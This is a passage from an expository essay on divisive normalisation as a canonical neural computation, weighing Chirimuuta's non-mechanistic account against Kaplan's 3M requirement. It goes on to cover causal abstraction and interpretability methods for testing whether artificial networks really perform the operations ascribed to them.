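Meanwhile, other researchers found that the same equation described cells in the retina, in higher visual areas, in the auditory cortex and in the part of a fruit fly's brain that processes smells. In 2012 Carandini and Heeger concluded that all these cases shared a computation, but that no single mechanism was likely to account for them all. They called normalisation a canonical neural computation, one of a set of "standard computational modules that apply the same fundamental operations in a variety of contexts". Their other examples include linear filtering, which is the weighted sum that Hubel and Wiesel's model relies on, and exponentiation, which acts as a soft threshold.

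### Chirimuuta's argument

Mechanists expect a promising sketch to gain biological detail over time, as the equations for the nerve impulse did. The normalisation model instead lost its best candidate for a mechanism and then became more widely used. Chirimuuta thinks this happened because the model explains in a different way. Her argument has four steps:

1. Different mechanisms perform the same operation, normalisation, in different regions and species.
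2. Normalisation is widespread because it helps nerve cells to encode information.
3. An explanation that cites this benefit answers what-if questions.
4. Some models in neuroscience therefore explain without meeting the 3M requirement.

She argues that the two kinds of explanation serve different purposes, not that neuroscientists can study computation and ignore biology. Someone developing a drug for a brain disease needs a model of the mechanism, while someone trying to work out from a brain scan what a person is looking at does better with a computational model.

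### Whether it is the same operation everywhere

In his 2017 chapter on multiple realisation, Kaplan disputes Chirimuuta's remark that examining the various mechanisms explains little. He replies that a good explanation need not apply widely. If flies and monkeys normalise by different means, each needs its own mechanistic explanation, and having two explanations makes neither of them worse.

This reply seems right about any single cell. The discovery of normalisation in flies gave researchers no reason to stop investigating what suppresses a simple cell in a monkey. But the reply doesn't address why flies and monkeys have cells that behave alike, and a separate mechanistic explanation for each animal leaves that question open. Chirimuuta's argument is mainly about this second question, although her remark about explanatory weight seems to cover both.

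One can also doubt that the operation is the same. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that even within macaque primary visual cortex, the layers differ in how large an area the pool covers, which stimuli it responds to and how quickly it acts. Neuroscientists also adjust the equation to fit the system they are studying, for example by raising the drives to a power, giving some members of the pool more weight than others, or averaging the pool's activity over time. With so much freedom, "the same operation" could come to mean only that a response goes down when the neighbours are active. "Normalisation" can also refer to an effect instead of an operation. Zayyad and colleagues define it as a departure from the sum of the responses to each stimulus, and a cell could depart from that sum without dividing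 anything.

The different versions all still make the substantive claim that the pool's activity appears in the denominator. In the fly, as in the monkey, a second stimulus makes a cell behave as if its constant had become larger. If the second stimulus is not too strong, strengthening the first enough can offset this effect. A circuit that only capped the cell's response would not behave this way.

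The mechanisms may also vary less than they appear to, at least in the cortex. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* treats normalisation as a computational-level description that various mechanisms could implement. But it also cites evidence that normalisation works through recurrent amplification, in which cells excite one another in loops and boost weak inputs more than strong ones. If one such mechanism operated throughout the cortex, the resemblance between cortical areas might reflect shared circuitry, though the resemblance between mammals and flies would still need another explanation. Carandini and Heeger had considered an explanation of this kind and rejected it because the mechanisms appeared to differ.

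### Why normalisation is so common

Chirimuuta explains the resemblance with the theory of efficient coding, which holds that sensory systems are organised to transmit as much useful information as they can with limited resources. Sustaining high firing rates uses a lot of energy, so a nervous system wastes energy when it sends the same information twice.

Natural images contain much redundancy. Fred Attneave noted in 1954 that the brightness of one point in an image often predicts the brightness of the next. JPEG compression uses this predictability to produce smaller files than bitmaps, which store every pixel. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that the early stages of vision also remove redundancy. They can do this by making the responses of different cells more independent, so that each cell's response reveals less about the others.

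It is fairly easy to see why division would help. Contrast varies from one part of a scene to another, and it affects all the cells that respond to the same part. Let each cell's drive be *ca*<sub>i</sub>, where *c* is the local contrast and *a*<sub>i</sub> depends on the pattern. Before normalisation, a strong response in one cell is a sign that its neighbours are probably responding strongly too, because they share *c*. After normalisation, the response is

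*R*<sub>i</sub> = *ca*<sub>i</sub> / (σ² + *c*Σ*a*)

When *c* is large, this is close to *a*<sub>i</sub>/Σ*a*, which does not depend on contrast. In 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed in simulations that normalisation makes responses in early vision and hearing more independent. Shawn Olsen and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2010 simulation of the fly's sense of smell. Their simulation reduced each cell to a single number and covered 24 of about 50 cell types, so it could hardly have shown anything about the fly's membranes or synapses.

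These results show that normalisation is useful, but not that brains normalise because it is useful. Chirimuuta assumes that some process, whether evolution, development or short-term adaptation, tends to improve how the brain encodes information, but she leaves others to determine which. She does not assume that the brain's code is optimal. Researchers work out what an ideal system would do, compare it with the real one, and treat a resemblance as explanatory. But a resemblance can arise for other reasons. For example, normalisation might have spread because it keeps circuits stable, with more efficient coding as a side effect.

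Another weakness is that nobody thinks normalisation has the same role everywhere. Chirimuuta acknowledges this, and the goals she lists are quite different. Removing redundancy is of no obvious use to a circuit that has to pick the strongest of several signals. If normalisation serves one purpose in the retina and another in a circuit for choosing, no single need explains why both have it. Each purpose would require its own explanation, and Kaplan's point about mechanisms would apply to those explanations too. Chirimuuta could answer that many of the purposes have something in common, since cells with a limited range of firing rates must respond to signals that vary enormously in strength. This is plausible, but much vaguer than the explanation about redundancy in images.

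### What-if questions about coding

Chirimuuta defends normalisation with Woodward's test, which requires an explanation to let us answer what-if questions. She uses this test because mechanists accept it too, rather than a looser one that requires only that a model predict and unify many findings. If the brain's code is adapted to a problem, a different problem should have led to a different code, so an explanation that cites the problem lets us answer what-if questions about the code.

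Chirimuuta's best evidence is a 2001 study by Martin Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli. They showed that the way the early visual system should remove redundancy depends on the statistics of natural images, and that the system can change its strategy over short periods as it adapts. An experimenter can intervene on the images an animal sees and observe the effect, so the explanation is causal by Woodward's standard, as Chirimuuta accepts. In her view, computational explanations are distinct because they do not describe a mechanism, but they can still be about causes.

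She compares the difference to the biologist Ernst Mayr's 1961 distinction between proximate explanations, which describe how an organism's parts produce a trait now, and ultimate explanations, which describe why the organism came to have the trait. The inputs and ion channels of a simple cell belong to the proximate explanation of its behaviour, and the statistics of images belong to the ultimate one.

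The benefits of removing redundancy do not explain why the cell's response fell from 0.5 to 0.33 when the horizontal bar appeared, just as the advantages of camouflage do not explain how a chameleon's skin changes colour. From the equation, we can calculate that a horizontal bar with half the drive would have reduced the response only to 0.4, and that there would have been no suppression if the neighbour had not belonged to the pool. But we can't use it to predict what a GABA blocker would do. The operation and the problem therefore answer different what-if questions. Chirimuuta's evidence supports explanations that cite the problem. Whether the operation alone explains an individual response depends on whether we accept an explanation that answers questions about stimuli but not about drugs.

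### Three kinds of minimal model

Someone who accepts all this might still say that the normalisation equation meets the 3M requirement, because its variables stand for the drives of cells, and cells are parts of the brain. Chirimuuta anticipates this objection, and her answer depends on distinguishing three kinds of minimal model, all of which leave out detail on purpose.

| Kind | What it keeps | Example | Why the missing detail does not matter |
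|---|---|---|---|
| A-minimal | The causes that make a difference to the behaviour | Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse | The omitted details make no difference to the behaviour |
| B-minimal | Behaviour that many physical systems share | Models of matter close to a phase transition | The mathematics shows that the behaviour does not depend on it |
| I-minimal | The information processing that a cell or population performs | Normalisation, the Gabor filter | Systems with different biology face the same coding problem |

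An A-minimal model still describes a mechanism in outline. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations apply to cells from many species because they describe the changes in conductance and leave out the structure of the ion channels. Mechanists such as Levy and Bechtel can welcome such models, which are compatible with the view that all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic.

B-minimal models come from the philosopher Robert Batterman's work on physics. Close to a critical point, materials made of different molecules can behave in the same way, and a single number, the critical exponent, describes them all. Physicists can derive this mathematically, which shows why the differences between the molecules don't matter. Neuroscientists have no comparable derivation showing that ion channels and synapses make no difference to normalisation.

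Chirimuuta introduces the I-minimal model to cover the remaining cases. The "I" stands for both "interpretative" and "informational". She takes the first term from a textbook by Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott, which divides models into descriptive, mechanistic and interpretive. She observes that Kaplan quotes the same page but mentions only the descriptive and mechanistic models.

She concedes that one could treat the normalisation equation as A-minimal, with the pool term as a very abstract description of inhibition. But she argues that this would miss what the systems have in common, since their mechanisms differ even when we describe them very abstractly. If the pool term means "inhibition from neighbours", for example, it does not describe a system that normalises by weakening excitatory synapses.

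Abel Wajnerman Paz defends the mechanistic reading in *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation* (2017). He argues that neuroscientists already interpret these models as descriptions of mechanisms, and that the models explain only when interpreted this way. On his view, a canonical computation is a standard component that the brain arranges in different ways to build different mechanisms. The idea is then useful because it shows how a few basic components can underlie many abilities.

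His interpretation fits quite well with what Carandini and Heeger wrote about modules, and it also fits how an engineer treats an amplifier as one part in a diagram, whatever is inside it. For someone studying the whole visual system, a population of cells that normalises is one such part, and saying what it does helps to explain the system mechanistically. But the equation is still not a mechanistic explanation of the population's own behaviour. Explaining why the population normalises would require looking inside it, and the mechanism there differs between systems.

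Maria Serban's position in *The scope and limits of a mechanistic view of computational explanation* (2015) is closer to Chirimuuta's. She criticises the proposal that computational explanations are a kind of mechanistic explanation, and argues that at least some of them are partially independent of mechanistic constraints. Partial independence seems right for normalisation, because researchers kept the equation when shunting inhibition failed as an account of its mechanism, but would have to give it up if they found that the cells subtract rather than divide.

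### The Gabor filter

Because the normalisation equation does mention cells, Chirimuuta needs a case where a mechanistic reading isn't available. She uses the Gabor filter, a standard description of a simple cell's receptive field. In one dimension it is

*g*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/4*s*²) cos(2π*fx*)

where *x* is the position in the image. The cosine is a wave with *f* cycles per degree of visual angle, so it alternates between regions where light excites the cell and regions where light inhibits it. The exponential is a bell curve that makes the wave fade out on both sides. The two-dimensional version describes the long, thin receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel mapped. Neither *s* nor *f* stands for a synapse, a cell or anything else in the cortex. Kaplan regards a similar description of cells in the retina as a summary of data that explains nothing, and he would presumably say the same about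 this one.

The physicist Dennis Gabor introduced the function in 1946, in work on communication signals. A signal can't be both very short and very pure in pitch, because a pure tone has to last for several cycles. The same trade-off applies to images. A cell that responds only to stripes of a certain width needs a receptive field big enough to contain some stripes, so it can't also locate them very precisely. If the spread of the filter in position is *s*, its spread in frequency is at least 1/(4π*s*). A spread of 0.1 degrees allows a precision of about 0.8 cycles per degree, and doubling the first halves the second. Gabor's function reaches this limit. (Strictly speaking, a pair of filters reaches it, one with a cosine and one with a sine.)

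In 1985 John Daugman proposed that simple cells have receptive fields of this shape because the shape lets them measure position and frequency with the least possible joint uncertainty. Chirimuuta argues that this explanation passes Woodward's test. If the visual cortex needed information about position but not frequency, we would expect receptive fields that reduce uncertainty about position alone. So we can use the explanation to answer a what-if question even though none of the model's parameters correspond to parts of a mechanism.

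This answer probably can't be tested, because no experimenter can remove the brain's need for information about frequency. There is also a rival explanation for the shape of the receptive fields. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an artificial network to represent patches of natural images with few units active at a time, and its units developed receptive fields similar to those of simple cells. The two explanations have different implications for what would happen if the images had been different, because Daugman's limit holds mathematically for any images, whereas Olshausen and Field's result depends on the images used in training. So a good fit between the Gabor filter and real cells is not enough to decide which what-if answers to believe.

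A mechanist could also object that the Gabor function only describes the shape of the receptive field, and that the argument about uncertainty explains why cells have that shape. The 3M requirement could then still hold for models of how something works, while explanations of why it works that way would follow other rules. But this would be a considerable retreat from Kaplan's claim that all explanatory models in computational neuroscience are mechanistic. Chirimuuta adds that anyone who refuses to count such models as explanatory will have trouble with the rest of biology, where scientists often explain a trait by comparing it with an ideal solution to a problem.

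### A test on natural images

Most of the early evidence for normalisation came from bars and striped patterns, which are easy to control but a poor sample of what animals see. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (Burg, Cadena and colleagues, 2021) tested the normalisation equation on more natural images and compared it with an artificial network that had no built-in normalisation.

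Burg and colleagues used recordings from 166 cells in the primary visual cortex of two macaques. The monkeys had viewed 7,250 small greyscale images, a fifth of them photographs and the rest synthetic textures based on the photographs. Each image stayed on the screen for 60 milliseconds. Each model predicted how many times each cell fired between 40 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. A cell's response varies even when the image is the same, and on average only about 28 per cent of the variance in firing depended on the image. They scored each model on how much of this image-dependent variance it captured.

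Their normalisation model has 32 filters that slide across the image. It raises each filter's output to a power and divides it by a constant plus a weighted sum of the outputs of all the filters. A final stage combines the results to predict each cell's firing. The researchers allowed this stage to add but not subtract, so that any suppression had to come from the division. They fitted the filters, powers and weights to the recordings.

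| Model | Explainable variance captured |
|---|---|
| Single weighted sum per cell, followed by a non-linear rule | 16.3% |
| Filters and final stage, without division | 46.6% |
| With division, all filters in the pool weighted equally | 48.9% |
| With division, weights learned | 49.6% |
| Convolutional network with three layers | 52.3% |

The score for the single weighted sum comes from an earlier analysis of the same recordings. It is low mainly because such a model cannot describe complex cells, which respond to a bar of the right angle anywhere within a small region. Adding division to the filters raises the score by 3 percentage points, which closes a little over half the gap to the convolutional network. That network applies layers of filters to the outputs of earlier filters, with no explicit division by a pool.

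The average difference of three points understates the effect of normalisation, an operation that neuroscientists call canonical. Burg and colleagues showed the fitted models a striped pattern at each cell's preferred angle and then laid a second pattern across it at right angles. About half of the cells in the model with learned division showed suppression of more than 10 per cent, compared with almost none without it. Photographs rarely isolate this effect, so a model can miss it and still score fairly well on them. The pattern test is more informative for a philosopher who cares about what-if questions, because it changes one thing about the stimulus and checks whether the model responds as a real cell would.

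Heeger's original model treats all nearby cells alike, whatever their preferred angle. In the fitted model, filters with preferred angles within 45 degrees of a given filter's own contributed about 1.5 times as much to its division as filters with dissimilar angles. Those within 10 degrees contributed about 2.3 times as much as those at right angles. Each filter therefore has a different denominator, so the division no longer exactly preserves the ratios in the earlier example. Earlier experiments, mostly on cats, had found that suppression hardly depended on angle in most cells, so the result may be specific to monkeys or to natural images.

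This finding gives the efficient-coding explanation some support. Schwartz and Simoncelli had argued twenty years earlier that if normalisation serves to remove redundancy, cells should normalise one another more strongly the more their responses depend on each other. Heeger's equation alone does not imply this. Burg and colleagues found the predicted pattern without building it into their model. But the agreement is only qualitative, and they did not change the images to see whether the normalisation pool would also change.

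Their work also suggests what mechanism to look for. The weights connect filters in a model and are not measurements of synapses, but a pool that favours similar angles would make sense if inhibitory cells mainly suppressed cells with the same preference. Burg and colleagues point to studies of mice in which individual inhibitory cells acted most strongly on cells that shared their visual preferences. If inhibition explains the pool, normalisation would have led researchers towards a mechanism even though the equation does not describe one.

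The convolutional network predicts the cells better than any of the normalisation models, but it has no normalisation pool whose weights researchers could inspect. It also shows cross-orientation suppression, though in fewer cells than the model with division. Burg and colleagues take this as a sign that its deeper layers approximate normalisation. The suppression alone is weak evidence that the network divides, because a network can reproduce one effect of division without dividing.

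## When a network really performs the operation ascribed to it

Besides cross-orientation suppression, normalisation can cause response averaging, which researchers have looked for in several artificial networks. When a monkey sees two objects at once, a cell in its inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, responds at roughly the average of its responses to each object alone. Normalisation would produce this averaging, just as it does for two high-contrast bars, so a network whose units average might be normalising. But other operations can produce responses that look like averages, and a summary statistic can suggest averaging in a network where few units do it.

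### Averaging over several objects

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, looked for averaging in VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded how units responded to single objects at three locations and to groups of two or three objects. They then plotted the response to each group against the sum of the responses to its members. The slope is 1 if units add, 1/2 if they average over two objects, and 1/3 if they average over three. The researchers kept only units that responded at all three locations, because a unit sensitive to only one location can't show how responses to several objects combine.

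In layer 37, near the end of the network, the slopes were 0.60 for two objects and 0.42 for three. They fell almost steadily through the later layers, towards the values measured in monkeys.

Jacob and colleagues ran the same analysis on an untrained copy of VGG-16 with random weights, and its responses fitted averaging perfectly. The copy responded in nearly the same way to every picture, with a correlation of 0.98 between its activations for any two natural images. If a unit responds with 10 to a bicycle, 10 to a guitar and 10 to both together, the slope of the combined response against the sum of the separate responses is 10/20, or 0.5. With three objects, the slope is 10/30. Averaging predicts these same slopes, so a network that could barely distinguish one picture from another got the best score. Jacob and colleagues rightly dismissed the result as trivial.

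Even in a selective unit, the slope does not show which operation the unit performs. The following table compares a unit that averages its two single responses with one that gives the larger of them.

| Responses to each object alone | Sum | Unit that averages | Unit that takes the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 and 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

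An ordinary regression line has a slope of exactly 0.5 for both units, so we have to look at the individual points or the line's intercept to tell them apart. The alternative is realistic, because VGG-16 has several layers that keep only the largest activation in each small region of the image.

### When the mean hides the units

In *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023) compared five networks with brain scans of ten people. The scans recorded activity in the lateral occipital cortex, the human counterpart of the monkey area, while the participants viewed bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes, alone or in pairs. The scanner measured activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons.

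The mean slope for the most reliable voxels was 0.57, close to the 0.55 that an earlier study found in single monkey cells. In 8 of the 15 network layers that Mocz and colleagues examined, the mean slope did not differ significantly from the human one. But the individual slopes were distributed differently. About 75 per cent of voxels had a slope between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 5 to 35 per cent of network units, depending on the layer.

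An example with two units shows how this can happen. Each responds with 10 to a bicycle alone and 10 to a guitar alone. When both objects appear, the first unit responds with 4 and the second with 16. Their slopes are 4/20 and 16/20, or 0.2 and 0.8, and the mean is 0.5. Averaging predicts a response of 10 from each unit, but the first shows far more suppression than that, and the second comes close to adding its responses to the two objects.

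Mocz and colleagues therefore also compared the whole pattern of responses to a pair with the average of the two single-object patterns. In the two-unit example, this means comparing (4, 16) with (10, 10). The correlation was above 0.8 in every layer, but only the last layer of one network, ResNet-50, matched the brain. Restricting the analysis to units with slopes near 0.5 brought 3 of the other 14 layers up to the human level. Training ResNet-50 to rely more on shape than on texture made its mean slopes more like the brain's but did not bring its pattern correlations closer to the brain's.

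The comparison between voxels and units is not entirely fair. A voxel containing equal numbers of neurons with slopes of 0.2 and 0.8 would have a slope of about 0.5, so voxels could cluster around that value even if neurons did not. Mocz and colleagues describe a similar spread in recordings from single monkey cells, which makes this explanation less likely. A better comparison would pool network units into artificial voxels before calculating the slopes.

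Neither study changed anything inside a network. Both describe how responses to groups of objects relate to responses to single objects, and several operations could produce the same relationship. To claim that a network performs a particular operation, we need to match something inside the network with that operation's variables.

### The triviality problem

Early theories of computation required only a mapping from the states of a physical system to the states of a computational model, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this requirement is so weak that almost any physical system would count as performing almost any computation.

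Suppose a stone warms from 15°C at noon to 17°C at one o'clock and 20°C at two. We can write a dictionary in which 15°C means "the inputs are 7 and 3", 17°C means "L is 4 and R is 0", and 20°C means "the output is 4". Under this dictionary, the stone has gone through the same steps as the edge network and computed |7 − 3|, but under a different dictionary it has multiplied 7 by 3.

One objection is that whoever wrote the dictionary did the arithmetic, not the stone. The stone also fails Woodward's test, because nothing about it determines what the output would have been for the input (9, 3). David Chalmers proposed in 1996 that a system performs a computation only if it divides into parts whose causal relations mirror those between the parts of the computation. This condition excludes the stone but doesn't specify what counts as mirroring, which theories of causal abstraction define exactly.

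### Causal abstraction, step by step

A causal abstraction is a simple causal model that gives the same results as a detailed one when matching interventions are made on both. A causal model consists of variables and rules that set each variable's value from the values of others. For example, an algorithm for adding three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, can be written as a causal model with one intermediate variable, *S*. The model sets *S* to *x* + *y* and the output to *S* + *z*. A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for every unit.

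All the networks in this example give the right total for every input, so their outputs can't show whether they add *x* and *y* first. An interchange intervention can. It works as follows:

1. Propose which part of the network corresponds to *S*.
2. Choose a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 7).
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but set *S* to its value on the source, which is 9. The output is 9 + 3, or 12.
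4. Run the network on the base, but copy in the activation that the proposed part has on the source. The proposal passes if the output is 12.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs. The share that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The two inputs total 6 and 16, so the network cannot reach 12 just by adding up one of them. The table shows what happens in three networks, each with two units between the inputs and the output. The output adds the two units in the first and second networks and copies the first unit in the third.

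| Network | What its two units hold | What we copy from the source | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *x* + *y* and *z* | First unit | 12 |
| Second | *x* and *y* + *z* | First unit | 9 |
| Second | *x* and *y* + *z* | Second unit | 13 |
| Third | *x* + *y* + *z* and *x* + *y* − *z* | First unit | 16 |
| Third | *x* + *y* + *z* and *x* + *y* − *z* | Second unit | 6 |
| Third | *x* + *y* + *z* and *x* + *y* − *z* | Half the sum of the units | 12 |

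Only the first network matches the algorithm. The second performs a different one, which adds *y* and *z* first, so no combination of its units recovers *x* + *y*.

In the third network, no single unit holds *S*, but half the sum of the two units always equals *x* + *y*, and half their difference equals *z*. Half the sum is 9 on the source, and half the difference is 3 on the base. Combining these and converting back gives unit values of 12 and 6, and so an output of 12. The network holds *S* across both units, and we would have missed it by testing one unit at a time.

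A fourth network passes the test without performing the operation ascribed to it. Its three units hold *x*, *y* and *z* separately, and the output adds all three in one step. Copying the first two units together gives 4 + 5 + 3, or 12, so the network passes as one that adds *x* and *y* first. If we copy the last two units instead, it passes as one that adds *y* and *z* first. The network has no stage at which it has added only two of the numbers, so the test shows only that we can control it as if it did.

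### An account of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to say what it takes for a network to implement, or carry out, a computation. We must be able to redescribe the network's states in new variables without losing any information, as we did with half the sum and half the difference. We must then be able to group these new variables so that each group corresponds to a variable in the algorithm. Finally, the two models must agree about interventions. In symbols,

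τ(Run(*L*<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Geiger and colleagues present a necessary condition for a network *L* to implement an algorithm *H*, under the slogan "no computation without abstraction". The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates an intervention *i* on the network into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same result as translating the intervention with ω and running the algorithm under it.

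They allow redescription because trained networks seem to require it. One of their examples, from research on animal cognition, is a task in which someone sees two pairs of items and has to say whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the items in the first pair, then those in the second, and then the two results. When Geiger and other co-authors examined a network that had learned this task, they found no groups of units that corresponded to these steps, but they did find the steps after rotating the space of activations, which mixes the units much as the third adding network does.

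This requirement resembles the 3M requirement, because each variable has to correspond to something in the network. But the correspondence can be very indirect. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares the first pair and then goes straight from all four items to the final answer, without ever comparing the second pair. We can still define a variable for the second comparison, because the first comparison and the final answer together determine what it would give. To set this variable, we have to replace the rule that one part of the circuit follows, not just that part's value. Many people would deny that the circuit compares the second pair, yet it satisfies the definition. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an exact match guarantees only that two models agree under corresponding interventions, and does not show where in the detailed model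 each variable of the simpler one is represented.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

If redescription can be as complicated as we like, the triviality problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
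- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

The second assumption matters most. If every input produces a unique pattern of activation, the pattern identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention and return a pattern that makes the network give that output. The mapping plays the same role as the dictionary for the stone. Unlike the stone, the network does respond to interventions as predicted, so also requiring causal relations does not solve the problem.

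The theorem covers only networks that perform the task. For untrained networks, the evidence is experimental. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses this to choose the answer. They looked for a variable representing the order in Pythia, a family of language models, using models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The mapping was a neural network, which they trained so that interventions would have the effects the algorithm predicts.

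With this mapping, untrained models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on test sentences. The two smallest models did not learn the task even with full training. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage, including before training. With a linear mapping, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

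The mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in its training data. Accuracy was low, which suggests that the mapping had adapted to particular names rather than finding a general variable for their order. It also failed on another task, where the algorithm required a copy of one of the inputs, and accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent even with a complicated mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the mapping's limited capacity. Researchers may therefore be unable to find every mapping that the theorem proves to exist, but they can find some from which they learn nothing about the network.

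Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion and are inclined to say that such a network implements every algorithm in their minimal sense, because each mapping gives real control over its behaviour. But they hold that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. Their position keeps the definition simple, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a very weak claim unless we know what kind of mapping supports it.

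### Restricting the mapping

The most common restriction is to linear mappings. This is reasonable because each unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so the network can easily use information that a weighted sum can recover. But linear mappings can miss information encoded in other ways. For example, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of an activation pattern encoded the symbol while its magnitude encoded the position. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since unrestricted mappings can find structure in anything. They know of no principled way to choose a compromise, and recommend linear mappings when researchers have independent reason to expect linear features.

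Linear mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a made-up rule of grammar under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a linear mapping can make it look as though one does.

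For example, a layer might have two units. One holds *g*, which is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and no later part of the network uses it. The other holds *n*, and the model produces a plural verb when *n* is above zero. "The man" gives *g* = −1 and "the woman" gives *g* = 1, but both give *n* = −0.5, so the model produces a singular verb for both.

Now suppose the mapping treats *g* + *n* as the variable for gender and *g* − *n* as everything else. For the woman, *g* + *n* is 0.5. We copy this value into the run on "the man" and keep that run's *g* − *n*, which is −0.5. Solving for the two units gives *g* = 0 and *n* = 0.5, and the verb becomes plural. The mapping has combined a unit that carries gender with a unit that controls the verb, although the network never connects them, so the intervention makes gender appear to control the verb. Sutter and colleagues call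 such a combination a parasite feature.

They found one in Pythia for the made-up rule. Nobody would propose that rule as an account of a real model, so this case is harmless. Their second case is more worrying because it involves a variable researchers had proposed. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and it might do so by carrying a one when the units add up to more than 9. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find such a variable using rotations, but they did using a slightly more flexible linear mapping.

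Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the mapping had found. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing two dimensions at random had no effect on average. They also set the two dimensions to a range of values and recorded how the answers changed. Real sums, with or without a carry, lay in a region where the answer did not change. The model added or subtracted 10 only in regions where neither kind of sum lay. For the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, the model's normal activations lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Unlike interchange accuracy, this check shows whether the model uses the variable when nobody is intervening.

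Tighter limits on the mapping might help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any activation vector. This limit would exclude mappings that create an effect by amplifying a weak signal. It would not exclude all parasite features, because rotations preserve length, and Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations can produce such features under stricter conditions.

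### Tests for a computational description

If no restriction on the mapping is enough, a claim such as "this network divides by the activity of a pool" needs other tests before it can explain the network's behaviour. Researchers must specify what in the network corresponds to the drive, the pool and the response, preferably before they see how well the equation fits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise treating even the choice between single units, features and populations as a hypothesis. The mapping should also be too simple to perform the operation by itself.

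The same analysis should fail on a network that cannot perform the task, such as an untrained copy. If it succeeds there, the description may still be correct, but training doesn't explain the result. For example, Jacob and colleagues found that units in VGG-16 that are selective for textures also tend to be selective for shapes. The tendency was even stronger in an untrained copy, so they attributed it to the network's architecture.

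The network must also use the quantity. Activity across much of the visual system reveals what category of object a person is looking at, but Hu and colleagues note that only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Geiger and colleagues add that an internal state represents something only if it can misrepresent that thing. In the task with two pairs, setting the state for "the second pair match" to "no" when they do match should make the network give the wrong answer.

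Removing a component tests whether the network uses it, but the result can mislead. Silencing a brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Language models can also compensate for missing components. Llama's 98.8 per cent is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that it doesn't use the supposed carry variable.

The operation must also yield predictions that its rivals do not. For example, if an intervention on the pool raises the denominator that two units share, division preserves the ratio between their responses, but subtraction does not. Units in the same layer of VGG-16 are not connected, so any pool would have to act through earlier layers, and researchers would have to intervene there.

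The published slopes allow a weaker test. If every object drives a unit equally and adds *p* to its pool, normalisation gives a slope for *n* objects of

(σ² + *p*) / (σ² + *np*)

The formula gives a slope of 0.60 for two objects only if *p* is twice σ². It then predicts a slope of 3/7, or 0.43, for three objects, close to the 0.42 that Jacob and colleagues found. But a unit that raises the total drive to a power, with no pool, predicts 0.45 after the same fitting. The untrained copy also fits the formula perfectly, with a constant of zero. The slopes are therefore too coarse a measure to show that VGG-16 performs division.

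Finally, the description should hold for inputs that were not used to find it. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves the two-pair task with shapes and facial expressions. If she really compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, the algorithm describes her behaviour only for a limited range of inputs. Jing Huang and colleagues applied a similar test to language models. They reported in 2025 that variables they had located with linear mappings helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two others when the currency changes.

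## One operation, several mechanisms

Engineers write division into the code of almost every large language model, so we don't need a mapping to show that these models normalise. Most of them are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of activations that its layers read from and add to, and normalisation layers rescale this list before other layers use it. Chirimuuta's case for a shared explanation relied on brains, whose mechanisms neuroscientists know only in part. Normalisation in transformers is a good test of what follows from multiple realisation, the performance of one operation by different mechanisms, because we can read the formula, replace it and measure the difference.

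### Normalisation layers

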